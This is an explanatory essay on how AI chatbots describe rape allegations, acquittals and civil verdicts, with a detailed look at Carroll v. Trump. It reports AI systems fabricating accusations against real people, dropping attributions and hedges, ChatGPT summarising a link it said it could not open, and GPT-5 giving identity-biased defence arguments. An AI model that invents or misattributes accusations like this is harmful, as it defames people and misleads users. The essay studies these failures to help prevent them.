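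Participants used a scale from 0 to 6 to answer questions about both people, such as how much empathy they felt for each, and the researchers averaged the answers into a support score. Participants then copied out the part of the report that had influenced them most. The table shows how many of those who saw a label cited the victim language, and how far the label shifted their support, measured as the difference between the two labelled versions in standard deviations.

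| Scenario | Cited the language | Shift for the accuser | Shift for the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man accused of sexually assaulting a woman | 36.5% | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Woman accused of sexually assaulting a man | 44.3% | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Sexual assault allegation between two men or two women | 34.3% | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Actor or plumber accused of assaulting his girlfriend | 37.4% | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Police officer who shot an unarmed civilian | 30.3% | 0.88 | 0.78 |

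In the last row, the civilian takes the accuser's place. Among people who did not cite the language, the only significant shift was 0.28, for the accused man in the first scenario. The other shifts were all 0.16 or less.

Flusberg and colleagues suggest that some readers assume the writer chose "victim" for a reason, and treat it as information about who deserves support. Others may not notice the word, distrust it or give more weight to the facts. But participants chose the passage that had influenced them after they had rated both people, so someone who already sided with the accuser may have copied the sentence that called her a victim because it matched their view. This would exaggerate the difference between the two groups of readers.

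Comparing all participants avoids that problem, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. The label still had an effect in every experiment, but a smaller one. The woman who accused her boyfriend scored 4.44 when the report called her the victim, 3.98 with no label and 3.84 when it called him the victim. In the first scenario, calling the woman a victim left her score at 4.37, while calling the man a victim raised his from 2.35 to 2.77.

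The word alone probably has an even smaller effect, because in the four assault experiments the quotation also said that the person deserved to be believed and described their trauma. Flusberg and colleagues think the label had more effect in the boyfriend case because the report gave few facts, which would make labels a greater concern in one-line AI summaries. However, their second experiment compared a sparse report with a detailed one and found no difference.

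News wording may also affect how people argue online. UC Davis' *When It Comes to Reporting on Sexual Assault in Media, Words Matter* describes a study of about 500 Twitter and Reddit posts from 2014 to 2019. The study linked language of disagreement in news reports, such as "but" and "hasn't", to toxic and profane reactions, more strongly on Twitter than on Reddit. The researchers suggest that readers who hear two sides feel uncertain and pick one to resolve the uncertainty. But the study found only a correlation, and bitterly disputed cases would produce both more "buts" and more insults, so it isn't a good reason to leave out Colin's denial.

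### Where the guides agree

News, court and survivor guides differ over "accuser" and "alleged" but agree on much else. They advise writers to name the alleged act. *Beyond the Headlines* (2025), guidelines on the UK press regulator's website, recommends "rape" over "non-consensual sex", and AP asks for the specific behaviour, such as groping or unwanted kissing. The guides also advise against suggesting that the victim was to blame. RAINN recommends leaving out a complainant's drinking unless it is directly relevant, which it can be if the question is whether she was able to consent.

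The guides also agree that writers should not state guilt as fact before a conviction. The CDC uses "perpetrator" without "alleged" only for people convicted in court. NC State University's summary of AP style says that before a trial, a reporter should write that a defendant was "indicted on a charge of killing" someone, not that the defendant killed someone.

Advice to use the active voice can conflict with the presumption of innocence. *Words Matter* (2025), a guide for UK public bodies, recommends "a man raped a woman" so that attention stays on the perpetrator. RAINN replaces "they were involved in a sexually-charged incident" with "the man sexually assaulted them". Using either sentence in an undecided case presents the man's guilt as fact. "Ruth says Colin raped her" is also active and names the act as plainly, but it attributes the claim to her. If Ruth has not used the word "rape",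 a summary can say "Ruth says Colin had sex with her after she told him to stop", if that is her account.

### How "she says he hit her" becomes "he hit her"

It is easy to cut "she says" from a summary because the sentence is complete without it, but the cut turns an accusation into a finding. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) call this "attribution drift" in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM about documents on the US dispute over TikTok, and found that an answer could present a senator's opinion about the app's dangers as fact. Of 40 answers, 12 contained some kind of unsupported statement. One person did all the checking, and the study is too small to give a reliable rate.

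Models also drop hedges such as "may". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then had another model judge whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase the certainty as to reduce it. Distortion was more common in news style. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, changed the certainty of 48.1% of the scientific findings when it paraphrased them and 74.8% when it rewrote them for a newspaper. Telling the models to preserve certainty reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

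Repeated rewriting can make a claim sound even more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A workplace complaint can easily be rewritten several times, such as in a human resources summary, a manager's briefing and the minutes of a meeting. Belem and colleagues used mostly small models and didn't test any allegations, so the rate for complaints like Ruth's could be quite different.

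A summary can also be too cautious. The scoring guide in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) counts a summary as faithful only if it keeps a claim's "epistemic strength intact", so the summary can't weaken or strengthen the claim. If Ruth's employer has established that Colin sent her 14 messages, a summary that calls them "alleged messages" weakens that finding.

Chatbots that remember their users have a related problem, because they store short notes about what users have told them. If a chatbot stores "Colin raped the user", it starts every later conversation by treating the allegation as proven. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) cites earlier work in which 55% of notes based on conversational hearsay lost the claim's source or uncertainty, compared with 7% of notes based on business email. Ruth's chats are much closer to conversational hearsay than to business email.

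Kwon tested a remedy by writing 60 claims in two ways, one with the source and uncertainty in brackets and the other with them in labelled fields. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compressed the notes to a tight word limit. Haiku preserved the claim's status in 30.3% of the labelled notes and 14.4% of the bracketed ones, while Sonnet preserved it in 56.1% and 40.8%. Even with labels, Haiku usually lost either the status or the whole claim.

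The labels helped least with the seven claims whose sources disagreed, where the gain was about 12 percentage points for Haiku and almost nothing for Sonnet. Kwon's explanation is that a single field has to fit two attributions into one clause. Ruth and Colin also disagree, so a note about their case might need one field for Ruth's account, one for Colin's, and a third for any official finding, which for now would read "none".

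### AI answers about public cases

A user who asks about a celebrity's case depends on the chatbot to preserve its sources' attributions. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), reports a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Of 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems. The EBU found that the assistants struggled particularly with topics that required them to separate fact from opinion and attribute claims properly.

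EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) gives examples that would be serious in a rape case:

- Copilot presented the White House's explanation of its tariffs as a fact. The equivalent is "he hit her".
- Gemini named the Swedish broadcaster SVT as a critic of Hungary's leader, Viktor Orbán, although the opinion was not SVT's. A chatbot could likewise write "according to the BBC, he assaulted her" when the BBC had reported only that she said so. Readers may find this more convincing than a claim with no source.
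- Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the site, he had not. In the same way, a chatbot might find no report of a charge and tell the user that the allegation is false.

These answers came from free versions in May and June 2025, and the systems have changed since. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% between two rounds. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish repeat of the study found similar problems. In May 2026, the startup Forum AI published a test of more than 3,100 questions, described in The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. According to the startup's own AI grader, nearly 36% of the answers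 about elections contained a factual error.

*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from August. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Discussing an undecided allegation is harder in one respect, because the model can't say that the claim is false and has to report both accounts and leave the question open.

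### The user's word or a neutral one

News guides are for people who write about both parties to strangers. A chatbot often writes to one of the parties, so it can usually say "you" instead of choosing a noun. If Ruth calls herself a survivor, the chatbot can use her word, because correcting her would sound like doubt and the word does little harm in a private conversation. If she calls Colin "my rapist", it can write "Colin" or "him" without repeating her phrase or objecting to it, because calling him a rapist would declare an absent person guilty.

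The chatbot also should not use a stronger word than she has. If she writes about "what happened at the flat", it can use that phrase until she asks what the law would call it.

A text that somebody else will read needs more care. In their first experiment, Flusberg and colleagues compared reports in which a friend called someone a victim with reports in which the person said it of themselves, and found no significant difference. Readers don't seem to discount the label when the speaker has an interest in it. If Colin tells the chatbot that he is the real victim and asks for a summary of the dispute, the summary should read "Colin says the allegation is false". It should also attribute Ruth's labels to her, whichever of them asked for the summary.

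### One news paragraph in three versions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to rewrite this invented news item:

> A production assistant claims that a television presenter raped her after a party in March. She admits she had been drinking, but says she told him to stop. He says she consented. Police are investigating and have not charged him.

An overcorrecting version might be:

> A television presenter raped a production assistant after a party in March, ignoring her when she told him to stop. Police are building a case against the survivor's attacker.

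The first sentence omits "claims" and "says", so the newspaper now states her account as fact. His denial is missing, and so is the fact that police have not charged him. "Building a case" suggests that the police have already made up their minds, and "survivor" and "attacker" also imply that he is guilty.

An undercorrecting version might be:

> A television presenter has firmly denied claims about an alleged encounter with a production assistant, who admits she was drunk at a party in March. Police have not charged him.

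The rewrite puts the denial first and adds the word "firmly". "Encounter" hides what she says he did, and "alleged" casts doubt on a meeting that he doesn't dispute. The rewrite also changes "had been drinking" to "was drunk", a claim that was not in the original. It leaves out that she told him to stop, and it mentions the lack of a charge but not the investigation.

A fair version might be:

> A production assistant says that a television presenter raped her after a party in March. She says she told him to stop. He says she consented. Police are investigating and have not charged him.

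The rewrite uses "says" for both people and keeps the word "rape" because that is her allegation. It omits the drinking because nothing in the item connects it to the dispute. If she had said that she was too drunk to consent, that would be part of the allegation, and the rewrite should keep it, using "says" rather than "admits".

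## How should an AI describe people who were acquitted, never charged or found liable only in a civil court?

The fair rewrite about the television presenter says that police are investigating and have not charged him. Once they charge him or close the case, that is no longer true, and an accurate description has to say who decided what and which standard they applied. A chatbot can get this wrong by calling an acquitted man a rapist, or by still writing "alleged" about a man whom a jury has convicted. It can also report an accusation that nobody made.

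### Nine ways a case can end

The table follows Ruth's allegation to each point where it might stop. It broadly follows English practice, and other countries differ in the details.

| Outcome | Who decided what | What it does not show | An accurate sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reported | Nobody in authority has considered the allegation | That it is false | "Ruth says Colin raped her. She has not gone to the police." |
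| Investigated without charge | Police or prosecutors saw no realistic prospect of conviction, or stopped for another reason | That Ruth lied, or that Colin did it and escaped | "Police investigated Ruth's allegation and did not charge Colin." |
| Charges dropped | Prosecutors ended the case before a verdict | Why they did so, unless they gave a reason | "Prosecutors charged Colin with rape in March and dropped the charge in June." |
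| Acquitted | The prosecution did not prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt | That nothing happened, or that Ruth lied | "A jury found Colin not guilty of raping Ruth." |
| Conviction quashed | An appeal court found the conviction unsafe | Whether he did it | "An appeal court has quashed Colin's conviction for rape." |
| Settled without admission | Nobody ruled on the claim, because the parties agreed terms | That the claim was true, or that it was false | "Ruth and Colin settled her claim, and he admitted no liability." |
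| Liable in a civil court | A judge or jury found the claim more likely true than not | That he is guilty of a crime | "A civil court found that Colin had raped Ruth and ordered him to pay damages." |
| Responsible, according to an employer or university | A manager or panel found a breach of its own rules, usually on the civil standard | That a court would agree | "Colin's employer found that he had broken its sexual misconduct policy." |
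| Convicted | A court found guilt beyond reasonable doubt, or he pleaded guilty | That other allegations against him are true | "A jury convicted Colin of raping Ruth." |

Suppose a court acquits Colin of a crime that Ruth accused him of. A chatbot reporting the verdict shouldn't add that an acquittal doesn't mean he is innocent. That is true of every acquittal, so it adds no information about his case, but it sounds like a hint that he did it. If the user asks whether the verdict proves that Ruth lied, the chatbot should say this, because it explains why the verdict doesn't prove that.

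When an AI mentions that charges were dropped or a conviction was quashed, it should include the reason if an official has given one. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court threw out Bill Cosby's sexual assault conviction in 2021 because an earlier prosecutor had promised not to charge him. In England, the Court of Appeal quashed Victor Nealon's conviction for attempted rape in 2013 after tests found another man's DNA on the victim's clothes. "His conviction was overturned" is true of both men, but it leaves out that only Nealon's appeal was decided on new evidence about who committed the crime.

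Settlements are also easy to misdescribe. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, says that the case settled and that Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant. Claims Journal says that he "later dropped" the case. Someone who read only the Claims Journal description would probably think he had given up.

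An AI should describe a workplace finding in the employer's own terms. "Found guilty of rape by his company" uses the language of a criminal court for a process that may have had no lawyers, no sworn evidence and a different definition of the misconduct. Writing that an employee "left after allegations" understates what happened if his employer investigated the allegations, upheld them and dismissed him.

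### What the jury decided in Carroll v. Trump

In 2019 the writer E. Jean Carroll said publicly that Donald Trump had raped her in a New York department store in the mid-1990s. Trump said she had made it up. She sued him twice, and the second lawsuit went to trial first, in the spring of 2023. It covered her claim of assault and a 2022 statement in which he called her account a hoax. The time limit for suing over the assault had long expired, but New York had temporarily lifted it for people assaulted as adults.

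The trial judge set out the evidence in a later ruling (Kaplan (2023), in *Memorandum Opinion Denying Defendant's Rule 59 Motion*). Carroll testified for most of three days, and two friends said that she had told them about the attack shortly afterwards. Trump did not testify or attend. The jury did not find that she had proved rape, but it unanimously found that he had sexually abused and defamed her, and awarded her $5 million.

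That last answer depended on how the New York criminal code, which the jury had to apply, defined rape. The code used "rape" only for penetration of the vagina by a penis. It called forcible penetration with fingers "sexual abuse", which was also a serious crime. Carroll had testified to both kinds of penetration.

Trump then argued that $2 million for the assault was too much, because the jury might have found only that he groped her through her clothes. Kaplan replied that nobody had given evidence of such groping, and that the jury had implicitly found that Trump forcibly penetrated her with his fingers. He wrote that Carroll had failed to prove rape as the code defined it, but had not failed to prove rape as many people understand the word. OPB's *A judge tossed out Trump's countersuit to E. Jean Carroll* (2023) reports that Kaplan dismissed the countersuit in August 2023, writing that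 forced penetration with fingers also counts as rape "in common parlance".

### How one word cost ABC $16 million

In March 2024 the ABC News anchor George Stephanopoulos said ten times in one interview that a jury, or juries, had found Trump liable for rape. Trump sued for defamation. ABC could point to Kaplan's remarks, but in July 2024 another federal judge, Cecilia Altonaga, refused to dismiss the suit. According to Cohen's *Judge won't dismiss Trump's defamation suit against ABC News and George Stephanopoulos*, Altonaga reasoned that Stephanopoulos was describing a jury's formal decision, not using "rape" in its everyday sense, and that the jury had found Trump not liable for rape.

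ABC settled that December, agreeing to pay $15 million towards Trump's presidential library and $1 million in legal fees (Associated Press, 2024). It also added a note to its website regretting "statements regarding President Donald J. Trump" (quoted in Poynter). No court ruled that ABC had defamed him, and Altonaga had said she was taking no view on that. A chatbot that says "a judge found that ABC defamed Trump" would repeat ABC's mistake of reporting a finding that nobody made.

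The legal risk of using the word "rape" therefore depended on what the sentence claimed. Kaplan held that Carroll's statement that Trump had raped her was substantially true, because it was about what he did. Stephanopoulos's statement was about what the jury found. An AI summary can turn one kind of claim into the other by changing only the subject of the verb.

Caution can also make a sentence false. When the Supreme Court turned down Trump's appeal in June 2026, a photo caption in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the $5 million a "settlement", which would mean that no jury had decided anything, although the article correctly described a jury's finding. Similarly, using "Carroll's allegations of sexual misconduct" after the verdict leaves out that a jury believed her on sexual abuse. "The jury rejected her rape claim" is accurate, but on its own it suggests that she lost.

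On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Trump's appeal of the $5 million Carroll verdict. JURIST's *SCOTUS declines Trump appeal of $5M E. Jean Carroll verdict* (2026) described this as ending his effort to overturn the verdict. He then asked the justices to reconsider, and they refused in August, according to Axios' *Trump fails to undo E. Jean Carroll verdict at Supreme Court* (2026). They gave no reasons either time, so saying that the Supreme Court "upheld the verdict" goes too far. CBS News' *Trump asks Supreme Court to overturn $83.3 million E. Jean Carroll case* reports that Carroll has received $5.6 million, including interest.

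Her other lawsuit produced a judgment of $83.3 million for what Trump said about her in 2019, during his first term. Trump has petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court, whose docket, *Donald J. Trump, Petitioner v. E. Jean Carroll* (2026), showed no decision in late November and listed the petition for the justices' conference of 4 December 2026. His lawyers argue that the lower courts wrongly held that he raised presidential immunity too late. The Justice Department has filed a separate appeal, arguing that the government should replace him as the defendant. Even if one of these appeals succeeds, the 2023 finding of sexual abuse will stand.

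The Justice Department is now investigating whether Carroll committed perjury in the two lawsuits, according to The Daily Record's *Trump asks Supreme Court to throw out E. Jean Carroll's $83M verdict* (2026), which mentions no charge. A chatbot that describes Trump with care should describe her with the same care, as someone under investigation.

If a user asks whether Trump is a convicted rapist, a fair answer could be:

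> No criminal court has convicted Donald Trump of rape. In 2023 a civil jury found that he had sexually abused the writer E. Jean Carroll in the 1990s. It did not find that she had proved rape under the narrow definition in the New York law it applied. The judge later wrote that the jury had in effect found that Trump forcibly penetrated her with his fingers, which many people would call rape. Trump denies assaulting her. In 2026 the US Supreme Court twice declined to hear his appeal against the verdict.

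This is longer than a plain "no", but the plain "no" would leave many users thinking that no court had found anything.

### What officials may say after an acquittal

The presumption of innocence in Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights still applies after a court acquits someone or prosecutors drop the case, so public authorities may not treat that person as guilty. The rule is harder to apply when another body has to look at the same events again, for instance to decide whether to pay compensation.

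Nealon's was one of them. He had spent 17 years in prison, but the United Kingdom refused to compensate him because the new evidence did not show beyond reasonable doubt that he was innocent. He argued that this refusal cast doubt on his innocence. In *Nealon and Hallam v the United Kingdom* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against him by 12 votes to 5. The court held that a later decision breaches the rule if it attributes criminal guilt to the person, which amounts to finding that the criminal case should have ended differently. Declining to find that he has proved his innocence does not attribute guilt to him.

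The test also applies to civil courts. After Colin's acquittal, a civil court may find that he probably did what Ruth describes and order him to pay her, but it may not add that the jury should have convicted him.

Article 6(2) applies to the state, so Ruth, a newspaper or an AI company can't breach it. If a police force publishes a statement that a chatbot drafted, the force is responsible for it. Private speakers are bound by other laws, which let them say more. In an English libel case, a conviction is conclusive proof that the person committed the offence, but an acquittal doesn't prove that he didn't. A newspaper that calls an acquitted man a rapist can still win if it proves to the civil standard that he is one.

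A chatbot cannot call witnesses, so it has little reason to say that an acquitted person is guilty when it speaks in its own voice. It should report the acquittal without hinting at guilt, as an official would. But a user such as Ruth may still say that Colin raped her after he is acquitted, and a chatbot can help her write about it as her own account. It should tell her that he might sue if she publishes it, but it should not tell her that the verdict obliges her to stop believing what she remembers.

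### Accusations that nobody made

An AI can also invent an accusation that nobody made. In 2023 the law professor Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment by professors at American law schools. One answer named Jonathan Turley, another law professor, and cited a Washington Post article about an incident on a student trip to Alaska. There was no such trip, article or complaint. Turley does not appear to have sued.

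If a language model has no reliable information, it may produce something that only sounds right. Volokh's request made this more likely because it called for examples whether or not the model had any.

Other errors attach real events to the wrong person. In 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as a child abuser and a fraudster. He had spent years reporting on trials for such crimes, and his name appeared beside them. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* seems to describe the same case, but it attributes the error to ChatGPT and doesn't name the reporter. German prosecutors declined to pursue Bernklau's complaint because no human had written the statements. No court appears to have ruled on it since.

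An AI system can also confuse two people with similar names. According to Quinn Emanuel, Microsoft's Bing combined Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Its summary used the word "however" to join true statements about each man, as if they described one person. The educator sued, but in October 2024 the court sent the dispute to private arbitration, which may never produce a public ruling.

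The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert over such an error. A First Nation near Halifax cancelled it after reading a Google AI summary that called him a sex offender, and later apologised publicly. According to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*, the summary said he had been convicted of a series of offences. He sued Google in Ontario in February 2026, and there appears to be no ruling yet.

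Words like "alleged" are no protection here. Some of the false statements in these cases were about accusations and others were about convictions. If there is no accuser, "he has been accused of assault" is as false as "he assaulted her", and it may be more believable because it sounds careful.

### What the courts have decided so far

American courts have issued two substantial rulings on invented accusations, and the outcomes differed because the cases were at different stages.

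In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist called Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit from a link. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links. Riehl kept asking, and it eventually produced a summary in which the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The real suit had nothing to do with embezzlement or with Walters. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds described in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025):

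- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't read the document, OpenAI's terms said that it made mistakes, and within about 90 minutes he had worked out that the summary was false.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was even careless. As a public figure he had to show much more, namely "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk.
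- Walters admitted that the output had done him no harm.

The ruling does not establish that a disclaimer always protects a company. Riehl had the real complaint in front of him, but the people who cancelled MacIsaac's concert had no comparable document. MacIsaac can also point to a lost booking, and Canadian libel law does not generally require a claimant to prove fault.

Lawyers can also lose track of an attribution. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026) says ChatGPT told a user that Walters "had embezzled funds", but the output said that a lawsuit accused him of it.

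Starbuck's case against Google concerns 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. These include claims that at least eight women had accused him of sexual misconduct, that he had sexually assaulted a minor and that he had a criminal record. He says all of this is invented, and Google doesn't contend that any of it is true. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit (Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

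Google had argued that Starbuck named nobody who read the statements, that he showed no actual malice and that he described no damage. Adams rejected all three arguments, under a rule that asks only whether he could conceivably win:

- **Readers.** Starbuck says that Google's own chatbot admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could hardly trust the chatbot on this point and on nothing else. At this stage the judge had to assume in his favour that it might be right.
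- **Malice.** Starbuck had written to Google's lawyers on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If the letters listed the falsehoods and the responsible people then did nothing, a jury might find that they knew.
- **Damage.** He described fear for his family's safety, which is enough under the law that Google wanted to apply.

The chatbot may well have made up the number of users too, since chatbots normally can't look up what they have told other people. The letters are stronger evidence. Volokh had already suggested in Reason (2025) that continuing to publish after such a warning might count as actual malice. That would give companies a reason to act on complaints, but it would do little for someone who learns of a false statement only after losing a booking.

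No court has decided whether Google defamed Starbuck. Judges deciding such a motion accept the claimant's facts for the sake of argument, and Adams says at the start of her opinion that she will often leave out "alleged" without endorsing the claims. A model that copies her sentences into a summary would therefore present Starbuck's claims as findings. Claims Journal wrongly reported that the case is about Google's older chatbot, Bard. Starbuck mentions Bard's 2023 statements only as background and isn't suing over them.

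### When the false statement is about an unknown person

Few people can afford a libel suit, and many false statements reach only the person who asked. People can also challenge false statements under European data protection law. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT about himself and got an answer falsely stating that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. The complaint relies on the rule that companies must keep personal data accurate, so Holmen does not have to prove that anyone else saw the answer or that OpenAI acted in bad faith.

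The Irish regulator has since taken the lead on the complaint, which noyb still listed as pending 20 months after filing it. Nobody has ruled on whether the accuracy rule covers sentences that a model makes up on the spot. ChatGPT no longer tells the murder story, apparently because it now searches the web when asked about Holmen. noyb wants the regulator to order more than that, including changes to the model itself.

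Correcting a model is harder than correcting a web page, because no single entry in it holds the false fact. In an earlier dispute over a date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, heise online reports. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write Turley's name. The block stopped the false story, but it also prevented users from asking about his published work, and a filter on a name affects everyone who shares it.

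### Old accusations against private people

An AI can also be asked about an old accusation that was actually made but never resolved. Suppose a colleague accused Colin in a public post, his employer's inquiry ended without a finding, and police never charged him. Eight years later, a recruiter types his full name into a chatbot and asks whether there is anything to worry about. The post is still online, but nobody wrote about the end of the inquiry, because the news rarely covers cases that end without a finding or charge.

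In *Bloomberg v ZXC* (2022), the UK Supreme Court held that a person under criminal investigation can generally expect privacy until the police charge him, partly because people tend to assume that a suspect is guilty. A strong public interest can outweigh this, and the press in the United States has far more freedom. English law also protects Ruth, because people who allege a sexual offence have lifelong anonymity unless they waive it or a court lifts it. This anonymity continues after an acquittal, so a chatbot should not help a user work out who the complainant was.

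The EU's right to erasure lets people ask a company to delete data about them that it no longer has good reason to hold. The right has limits, including freedom of expression, so a politician can't use it to remove well-sourced reports of his conviction. In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), people wanted search engines to remove links about old criminal proceedings. The EU's Court of Justice held that even where a link may stay, the search engine must arrange the results so that overall they reflect the person's current legal position, with the latest outcome first. The ruling is about search engines, but it is a good rule for chatbots too. For example, "A court acquitted him in 2019 of a charge brought in 2017" gives the right impression even to someone who stops reading halfway.

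The chatbot should leave the post out of its answer to the recruiter, because it is one unverified claim about a private person. If the chatbot repeated it, Colin could lose a job without any chance to reply. The chatbot could say that it doesn't search for personal allegations about private individuals, and that employers can request official criminal record checks where the law allows. It should give the same reply about candidates nobody has accused of anything, or recruiters will be able to infer an allegation from the refusal.

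A woman who has just started seeing Colin and feels afraid of him has a better reason to ask. She still can't get a reliable answer from an old post, but in England and Wales she can apply to the police under a scheme known as Clare's Law, which lets them tell her about a partner's history of violence if they think she is at risk. The chatbot can explain this and talk about what is frightening her without deciding what happened with Ruth.

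### When to search, give a date or decline

Cases continue after a model's training data ends. In February 2026 Quinn Emanuel correctly described Google's motion in the Starbuck case as pending. On 24 June Benesch wrote that early lawsuits against AI companies were struggling, and a month later Starbuck won his first ruling. A model trained on both documents would give a confident but outdated account. A mistake about a criminal case would be worse, because the model might call someone a convicted rapist after an appeal court had quashed the conviction.

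A model that can search should do so before it describes the legal position of any named person, even if it already has an answer. It should search for the latest outcome, since a search for the name alone will often return the arrest. It must check that the page is about the same person by matching a detail besides the name, such as an age, a job or a town. It must also read the page it cites. In a lawsuit in Minnesota, a solar company says that Google's AI summary described a nonexistent fraud case against it and listed sources that didn't mention one.

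If the model can't search, it can give the last outcome it knows with a date, and say that an appeal may have changed it. The date keeps the statement accurate if the outcome has since changed, but it doesn't support a claim that the model can't trace to any source. For example, "As of 2024, he had been accused of harassment" is still made up if nobody accused him.

Sometimes the model should simply stop. ChatGPT's first reply to Riehl, that it could not open the link, was correct, and the trouble began when it answered anyway. A user who asks for five professors accused of harassment may have to accept two, or none. For a private person about whom the model finds only rumour, it can say:

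> I haven't found a reliable public record about this, so I won't guess. That doesn't tell you whether anything happened.

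## What help should an AI give a user who is accused?

A chatbot that declines to repeat an old rumour about Colin protects him from strangers, but that doesn't help him once Ruth has complained and he has to respond to her complaint. He says the sex was consensual and wants help preparing for his meeting with human resources. The chatbot doesn't know whether he did what Ruth says.

### Four men who could send the same message

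Ruth may have agreed throughout, in which case Colin is innocent. He may be guilty, having carried on after he heard her say stop. He may have missed what she said and taken her stillness for consent. Or he may have been too drunk to remember, and be calling it consensual because he can't imagine himself doing anything else. He could type the same words in all four cases, so the chatbot needs to give help that it could defend in each.

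If Colin was mistaken about consent, a criminal court in England would ask whether his belief was reasonable, considering any steps he took to find out what Ruth wanted. Being drunk doesn't make a belief reasonable. The chatbot can explain this, but it should first suggest that Colin make a private note of what he remembers, because he may fit his memory to the legal test if he learns it first.

If an accused user is unsure what happened, the chatbot shouldn't decide for him. "I must have asked her, because I always do" describes a habit, and a chatbot that rewrites it as "You asked her" has invented a memory. "I don't remember" is an honest answer, though it may be a weak one at a hearing.

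### Why he should get help, and where it stops

International human rights law entitles anyone facing a criminal charge to prepare a defence. Nobody has charged Colin, but the reason for the rule still applies. An investigator who hears only from Ruth is unlikely to discover a mistake in her account. And if her account is accurate, Colin can more easily overturn a finding on appeal if it ignored his answer.

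Colin may be unable to afford a lawyer, while his employer has a human resources department and probably a lawyer of its own. Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos note in *The biased co-counsel* that defendants without lawyers often turn to cheap consumer AI tools to prepare their cases, so a chatbot that refuses to help hurts the poorest people most.

Colin may also be at risk of suicide, whether or not the accusation is true, since an accused person can lose his job and friends. If he writes that he can't see a way to go on, the chatbot should ask him directly whether he is thinking of killing himself, and help him reach a crisis service or someone who can stay with him. It should do this before it discusses the hearing or gives any view about what he did.

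A guilty man gets the same help as an innocent one, but explaining how a hearing works doesn't change the evidence against him. The chatbot can check a request by supposing that Ruth's complaint is true and asking whether the help would still be proper. Lawyers work within a similar limit. An English barrister whose client has privately confessed may still test whether the prosecution can prove its case, but may not tell the court that the client didn't commit the crime.

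Pressuring Ruth fails this check. In England it is a crime to intimidate a witness in a criminal investigation, and even a friendly "Can we talk?" may frighten her, so Colin shouldn't send it himself or through a friend. Inventing a message, editing a screenshot or agreeing a story with a flatmate also fails, even if Colin is innocent and thinks he is only helping the truth come out.

It is harder to recognize when a user is rehearsing a denial. If Colin has told the chatbot that Ruth said stop, it should refuse to draft a statement saying she didn't. If he has admitted nothing, it can tell him which subjects the meeting will probably cover, but it shouldn't write his answers, for the same reason that English courts ban witness coaching.

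### GPT-5 as a defence lawyer

A model can also do harm by supplying arguments that the user never thought of. Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos told ChatGPT-5 to act as a Greek defence lawyer known for aggressive strategies, whose client denied an accusation of rape. The client and the accuser knew each other and had both drunk alcohol at a social gathering. There was no immediate medical evidence of force, and the accuser went to the police 48 hours later. Each run was a new conversation, and the accuser was a woman in 30 runs, a man in 30 and a transgender woman in 30.

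The prompt included a request for ten reasons why a false or exaggerated allegation might arise. The table shows how many of the 30 replies in each group mentioned a motive.

| Suggested motive | Woman | Man | Transgender woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from a partner or family | 28 | 18 | 12 |
| Sabotaging the client's career | 8 | 26 | 10 |
| Financial or legal leverage | 4 | 22 | 9 |
| Revenge | 12 | 24 | 14 |
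| Activism or social justice | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Validating an identity, or coping | 2 | 1 | 22 |

The facts were identical in every run, and gaps such as 26 versus 8 are far too large to be due to chance. The model's suggested explanations for the 48-hour delay also varied, from regret or a relationship conflict if the accuser was a woman, to calculation if he was a man, to time to construct a story if she was a transgender woman.

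Since 2019, Greek law has punished sex without consent even if nobody used force. GPT-5 still based much of the defence on how the accuser behaved afterwards. In 29 of the 30 replies about a woman, it looked for signs that her life had gone on as normal, such as emojis in her messages.

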